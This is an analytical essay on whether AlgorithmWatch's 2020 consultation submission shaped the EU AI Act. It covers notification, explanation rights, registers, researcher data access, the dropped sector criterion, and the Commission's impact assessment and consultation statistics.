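AlgorithmWatch got most of what it asked for on notification, though only for high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that deployers must tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them. This duty is wider than the submission's recommendation because it covers private companies as well as authorities. It does not apply yet because it is in the postponed part of the law.

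For people who want to contest a decision, AlgorithmWatch asked for "all relevant information" about how it was made, a stronger right to inspect ADM systems and their documentation, and affordable remedies with an impartial review. It acknowledged that information helps in court only if the person has legal grounds for a claim, for example under anti-discrimination law.

The closest match is Article 86 of the AI Act, which was not in the 2021 proposal. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. A person who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 85 also lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the national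 body that enforces the rules.

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, but AlgorithmWatch had asked for inspection. If a claimant suspected discrimination, the city could tell her that the program flagged her file because of her housing history and that an official then opened an investigation. She could not use the article to test whether the program flags immigrants more often than other people with the same history. The explanation would also come from the city, her opponent in the dispute. The article doesn't offer legal aid or a cheaper procedure, so the cost of a challenge still depends mostly on national law.

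An equality body might be able to look further on her behalf. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation that the AI Act requires if they need it for their work. The European Commission's 2021 proposal also let them ask for technical tests when the documents did not settle whether someone had broken the law. Since the Omnibus, requests for documents under the AI Act go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. This helps the equality body deal with an uncooperative company, but makes it depend on how quickly another authority acts.

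### Centres of expertise

AlgorithmWatch and Access Now also wanted an independent centre of expertise in every member state. The centres would monitor systems, do research, advise government and industry, and help small companies with impact assessments and registration. They would be statutory bodies without regulatory powers, and would involve civil society groups and data protection authorities.

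Separating advice from enforcement may make a small company more willing to describe a problem, because the adviser cannot fine it. But AlgorithmWatch also expected the centres to create "a meaningful accountability system", and it is hard to see how they could do so alone. A centre that found a discriminatory welfare program could publish a report and alert a regulator, but AlgorithmWatch did not say that the centre would have a right to obtain the program or its data.

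The EU did not require member states to create such centres. The European Commission instead proposed national authorities with enforcement powers. Governments would have to give them enough staff with expertise in AI and fundamental rights, and the authorities could advise small providers. The final law adds two EU-level bodies, a scientific panel of independent experts and an advisory forum that includes civil society. Together, these bodies cover most of the tasks AlgorithmWatch listed, but no single independent national body is responsible for them all.

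### Data for researchers

AlgorithmWatch also wanted binding rules giving independent researchers, journalists and civil society organisations access to training data and results, because even a full register would not have let outsiders check whether a system treats people fairly. It proposed several tiers of access, with the most detailed data available only under strict conditions, such as in a secure computing environment. Its models included Findata, the Finnish authority that grants permits to use health data, and the E-PRTR, the EU's public register of industrial pollution.

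The AI Act contains no such right. In the 2021 proposal, the European Commission gave market surveillance authorities full access to training and test data, and to source code when they needed it to check compliance, but gave researchers nothing comparable. The adopted law keeps that distinction. A university that wants to study the three cities' fraud program still depends on the cities' cooperation or on freedom of information law.

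Online platforms are the exception. AlgorithmWatch had asked for them to provide research interfaces and archives covering content moderation, advertising and recommender systems. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law from 2022, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to open data to researchers vetted by a national regulator. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or elections, or the measures platforms take against them. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, which excludes most journalists. Article 40 also provides a second route, to data already publicly accessible on a platform, which researchers at non-profit groups can use too.

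The Commission enforced these rules in December 2025, when it fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

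## Did the submission influence the 2021 proposal?

The 2021 proposal moved closer to AlgorithmWatch's position on two points. The Commission dropped the general sector criterion and added a public database, though it lists products. Both changes came after the submission, but also after more than 1,200 other replies, a second round that drew over 130 comments, and a European Parliament resolution, so the timing is very little evidence that the submission influenced the proposal.

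The evidence of influence would be better if the Commission's own papers cited the submission or gave a reason that repeated AlgorithmWatch's argument. It would also be better if the draft law contained an idea that only AlgorithmWatch had put forward, or if someone involved in the drafting credited the group.

### Why the Commission dropped the sector criterion

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff document published with the proposal, is the main record of what officials considered and why they rejected some of it. Officials wrote that broad sectors "are not really helpful to identify specific high risk use cases", since an application can be low-risk in a risky sector, such as document management in the justice system, or high-risk in a sector that counts as low-risk.

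The first of these points was no reason to abandon the two-criterion test, because the second criterion already filtered out harmless uses, as the White Paper's example of hospital appointments showed. Only the second point exposes a fault in the test. AlgorithmWatch had made the same objection, and this is the closest match between its submission and the Commission's reasoning. But the fault is easy to find, and the Commission had partly acknowledged it in the White Paper by making an exception for recruitment software. In this passage, officials did not credit anyone with the point or use VioGén or Ghostwriter as an example.

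The European Commission came to agree with AlgorithmWatch about the problem but chose a different solution. Officials considered an option close to what AlgorithmWatch proposed, in which the law would contain only general criteria and each provider would judge its own system against them. The Commission accepted that this could catch dangerous uses that its own list might miss, but rejected it because companies would face legal uncertainty and higher costs in working out whether the rules applied to them.

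The Commission's impact assessment lists ten criteria used to draw up the list of high-risk uses. Two of them resemble AlgorithmWatch's, but these two, the severity of harm and the number of people affected, are considered in almost any risk assessment. AlgorithmWatch's unusual criterion was whether decisions rest on correlation or causality. Its inclusion in the impact assessment would have been strong evidence of borrowing, but it is not among the ten.

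The submission more plausibly influenced the entry in Annex III on police systems that assess the risk for "potential victims". Debates about predictive policing mostly concern suspects and offenders, so the mention of victims fits VioGén unusually well. The drafters could also have learned of VioGén through the consultation. Officials started from 132 uses of AI collected by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, considered others that Parliament and consultation respondents had identified as high-risk, and screened them against the criteria.

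The drafters may, however, have reused categories from the EU's 2016 data protection rules for the police, which already asked forces to distinguish where possible between suspects, victims and people who might become victims. Officials could also have read about VioGén in an article AlgorithmWatch had published, rather than in the submission.

### Why it wanted a database but no new impact assessment

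AlgorithmWatch had argued that protecting fundamental rights is impossible if nobody knows which systems are in use. The European Commission made a milder version of that argument. It wrote that without a public database, the law would fall short of its objectives, particularly on public trust and on enforcing existing fundamental rights law.

Officials named other sources for this view. One was a recommendation adopted on 8 April 2020, two months before the submission, by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It called for more transparency and oversight of AI systems with significant effects on fundamental rights. In its passage on registers, AlgorithmWatch also referred twice to a 2019 paper by the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, once on publishing impact assessments and once on notifying people. Some of the resemblance between the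 submission and the Commission's reasoning may therefore come from the Council of Europe's work, which both drew on.

Officials considered registering every high-risk system, including safety components of products. They also considered registering none. They rejected the first option partly because it could duplicate existing registers, such as the one for medical devices. Neither option was a list of the systems that authorities use, which AlgorithmWatch and Access Now had asked for. If their joint call had prompted the database, officials would probably have explained why they preferred a list of products.

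The Commission noted that Canada and the United States had introduced algorithmic impact assessments, and that the Council of Europe, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and some stakeholders had recommended them. It said a separate duty to carry them out was unnecessary because organisations using high-risk AI would normally have to do a data protection impact assessment anyway, and could interpret that assessment broadly enough to cover a range of rights.

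This removed much of what the register was supposed to contain, though it did not directly reject AlgorithmWatch's request, which was only that authorities publish the results of assessments. EU data protection law does not require organisations to publish their assessments.

### A footnote on Denmark

The Commission did not credit the submission in its passages on the risk test, the database and impact assessments, though it did credit campaigners elsewhere. The influence of an open letter from more than 60 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) is easy to trace because the Commission cited it when explaining the ban on social scoring, in which authorities rate people's trustworthiness across different areas of life. The Commission also listed requests from the letter that it had turned down, including bans on predictive policing and on using AI to allocate social security benefits.

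AlgorithmWatch appears in a footnote on social scoring, but only in the address behind a link. The European Commission gives two European examples of scoring systems with discriminatory or disproportionate effects: SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and a Danish system for identifying children at risk of neglect, named after the municipality of Gladsaxe. The link's address is garbled. It starts with a folder on the Commission's internal network and ends with AlgorithmWatch's name, the title *Automating Society* and the web address of the chapter on Denmark, probably because someone on the staff pasted a whole reference into the link field.

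This is good evidence that officials used AlgorithmWatch's 2019 survey when they wrote the document. It is weak evidence that the submission influenced them, because the submission had not asked for a ban on social scoring. The Commission may have valued the group more as a source of cases than as one of many respondents making demands.

### What other respondents wanted

The Commission also paid for an outside analysis of the replies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 408 position papers. They picked out up to three main arguments from each, then searched all the papers for views on four set topics: the definition of AI, costs, governance and the requirements for high-risk systems.

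| Position | Papers counted, out of 408 |
| --- | --- |
| The definition of "high-risk" is unclear or needs improvement | 74 |
| The two-step risk test is inadequate | 19 |
| The sector approach is wrong | 5 |
| Fundamental rights are important in AI regulation | 42 |
| There should be human rights impact assessments | 6 |
| The definition of AI is too broad | 37 |
| The definition of AI is too narrow | 27 |
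| The definition should include ADM systems | 15 |
| Ban remote biometric identification in public spaces | 19 |
| Allow it only with strict rules and safeguards | 19 |

These figures are minimums. A paper with five main arguments had at least two left out, so while only 19 papers were counted as criticising the risk test, some of the other 389 may also have criticised it. In AlgorithmWatch's paper, for example, the centres of expertise belong under governance and the biometric ban under requirements, but that still leaves four topics for three places: the risk test, registers, remedies and research data.

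The figures also combine people who disagreed with each other. Some of the 74 thought the definition of "high-risk" was too broad, while others thought it too narrow. Renda and colleagues counted at least five papers against the sector approach overall, and at least five from business associations and large companies, so the opponents they counted were apparently all businesses rather than campaigners. These businesses preferred assessing risk in context. Two of the three smaller companies that discussed risk assessment wanted to keep a sector approach.

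The Commission dropped the sector criterion, as both AlgorithmWatch and some large companies had wanted, so it is harder to attribute the change to either.

The questionnaire included a more general question about whether new requirements should apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission, 42.5% of respondents said yes and 30.6% had doubts. Small and medium-sized companies favoured the limit by 51% to 21%, while more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it.

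AlgorithmWatch fits neither group neatly. It objected to how the White Paper identified risky systems and asked the Commission to "revise and realign" the approach, which is different from asking for rules on every system. But it also wanted a register of all public-sector systems, whatever their risk. On the main question, the Commission sided with the 42.5% and left most other systems with no new duties.

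A general ban on biometric identification in public spaces had the support of 28% of respondents, and of 55.4% of the citizens who replied. Among civil society organisations, 29.5% called for a ban and 36.2% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation. The Commission considered a complete ban but rejected it because it would also prevent limited security uses, for instance when a terrorist attack is imminent. It proposed only a partial ban, although AlgorithmWatch and EDRi had plenty of public support on this point.

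### Whose demands were they?

Other groups shared several of AlgorithmWatch's demands. AlgorithmWatch had written the calls for registers and centres of expertise with Access Now, and ECNL made AlgorithmWatch's central request and complaint about priorities in nearly the same words. AlgorithmWatch and ECNL both wanted the Commission to build any future framework around the public interest and people's rights, and both asked for "equal access to resources and participation". Such repetition helps a campaign by showing officials that a demand has wide support, but it makes the influence of any one group almost impossible to isolate.

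Others reached similar positions in their own words. SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI, told the Commission in June 2020 that it was concerned about the framework for assessing high-risk applications. Liberties, a civil liberties group, went further than AlgorithmWatch by asking for mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments for all AI applications.

The idea behind the register also predated the submission. Renda and colleagues describe a 2018 framework from the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, in which public agencies would assess automated decision systems when buying them. They would tell the public what each system was for and how they used it, and people could comment and challenge the decision to use it. The study's bibliography also includes an article on the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers, so the Commission's advisers knew of at least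 two models for public disclosure besides the submission's.

### The European Parliament's different answer

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law on AI in a resolution that, like the White Paper, combined an exhaustive list of risky sectors with a list of risky uses. The sectors were employment, education, healthcare, transport, energy, the public sector, defence and security, and finance, banking and insurance.

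With that list, Ghostwriter would have met the sector criterion, and VioGén almost certainly would have too. The Commission could therefore have covered both of AlgorithmWatch's examples by lengthening its list, with Parliament's support, but it dropped the criterion instead. This suggests that officials had accepted the general objection to using sectors, whoever made it, and it rules out Parliament as the source of the change.

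Parliament's influence is clearer on the list of uses. The European Commission called its own list "largely consistent" with Parliament's and explained several differences. For example, it left out algorithmic trading because EU law already regulated it extensively. Parliament's list included the grading and assessment of students, which became the Annex III entry closest to Ghostwriter, and traffic management, which also has a counterpart there.

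### Research on the consultation

Civil society may have had its greatest effect before the consultation began. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the AI Act, notes that no new regulation was planned when the Commission's expert group started work in 2018. It attributes the change of course that led to the White Paper to legal gaps the experts had found, civil society's demands for binding obligations, and some companies' wish for legal certainty. AlgorithmWatch published its survey in that period, so any influence it had on the law may have come then, alongside that of many others.

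*Beliefs in the EU AI Act* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares submissions to the 2020 consultation with the adopted law. Lake uses the Advocacy Coalition Framework, a theory that groups participants in a policy dispute by their shared beliefs. The thesis finds that the disagreements cluster around coherent sets of beliefs that cut across industry and civil society. The dispute over the sector test fits this pattern, since large companies and AlgorithmWatch were on the same side.

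The approach also suggests that measuring a coalition's influence makes more sense than measuring the influence of one five-page paper. But Lake studies the 2024 law. By then, Parliament and the member states had spent three years changing the text, so a match between a submission and the final Act does not show whom the Commission listened to in 2021.

### AlgorithmWatch's response to the proposal

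AlgorithmWatch did not treat the proposal as a victory. In August 2021 it replied to the Commission's consultation on the draft, and AlgorithmWatch's *Draft AI Act* summarises that reply. The group welcomed the proposal's "agenda-setting character" but feared that it would not reliably achieve its stated objectives. It then repeated four requests from 2020:

- a public list of all ADM systems that authorities use, regardless of risk level, to complement the EU database;
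- binding rules on access to data for public interest research;
- accessible, affordable and effective remedies;
- a comprehensive ban on biometric recognition in public spaces that can lead to mass surveillance.

For the database, AlgorithmWatch again wanted the details it had listed in 2020, and it now expressly added the organisations that deploy each system.

AlgorithmWatch dropped its complaint about sectors because the Commission had dealt with it, but did not accept the new list as the solution. It wanted a mandatory impact assessment for every system, public or private, to determine the level of risk case by case, which was a much bigger demand than in 2020. It also now openly asked for the law to focus on automated decision-making and a system's impact instead of a type of technology.

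The summary does not mention the national centres of expertise. AlgorithmWatch instead asked for enforcement bodies with enough independence, money and knowledge of both technology and fundamental rights. This request suited the proposal, which already provided for enforcement bodies. AlgorithmWatch also raised matters it had left out in 2020, including outside checks on systems before they reach the market and workers' rights to information and participation.

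AlgorithmWatch's silence about the sector criterion is weak evidence against its influence, because a group lobbying for amendments has little reason to discuss what it has already won. The demands it repeated are better evidence. In 2021 it still had to ask for the part of the registers that mattered most to it, a public record of what authorities use. Lawmakers added a limited version of that record only after the Commission had published its draft.
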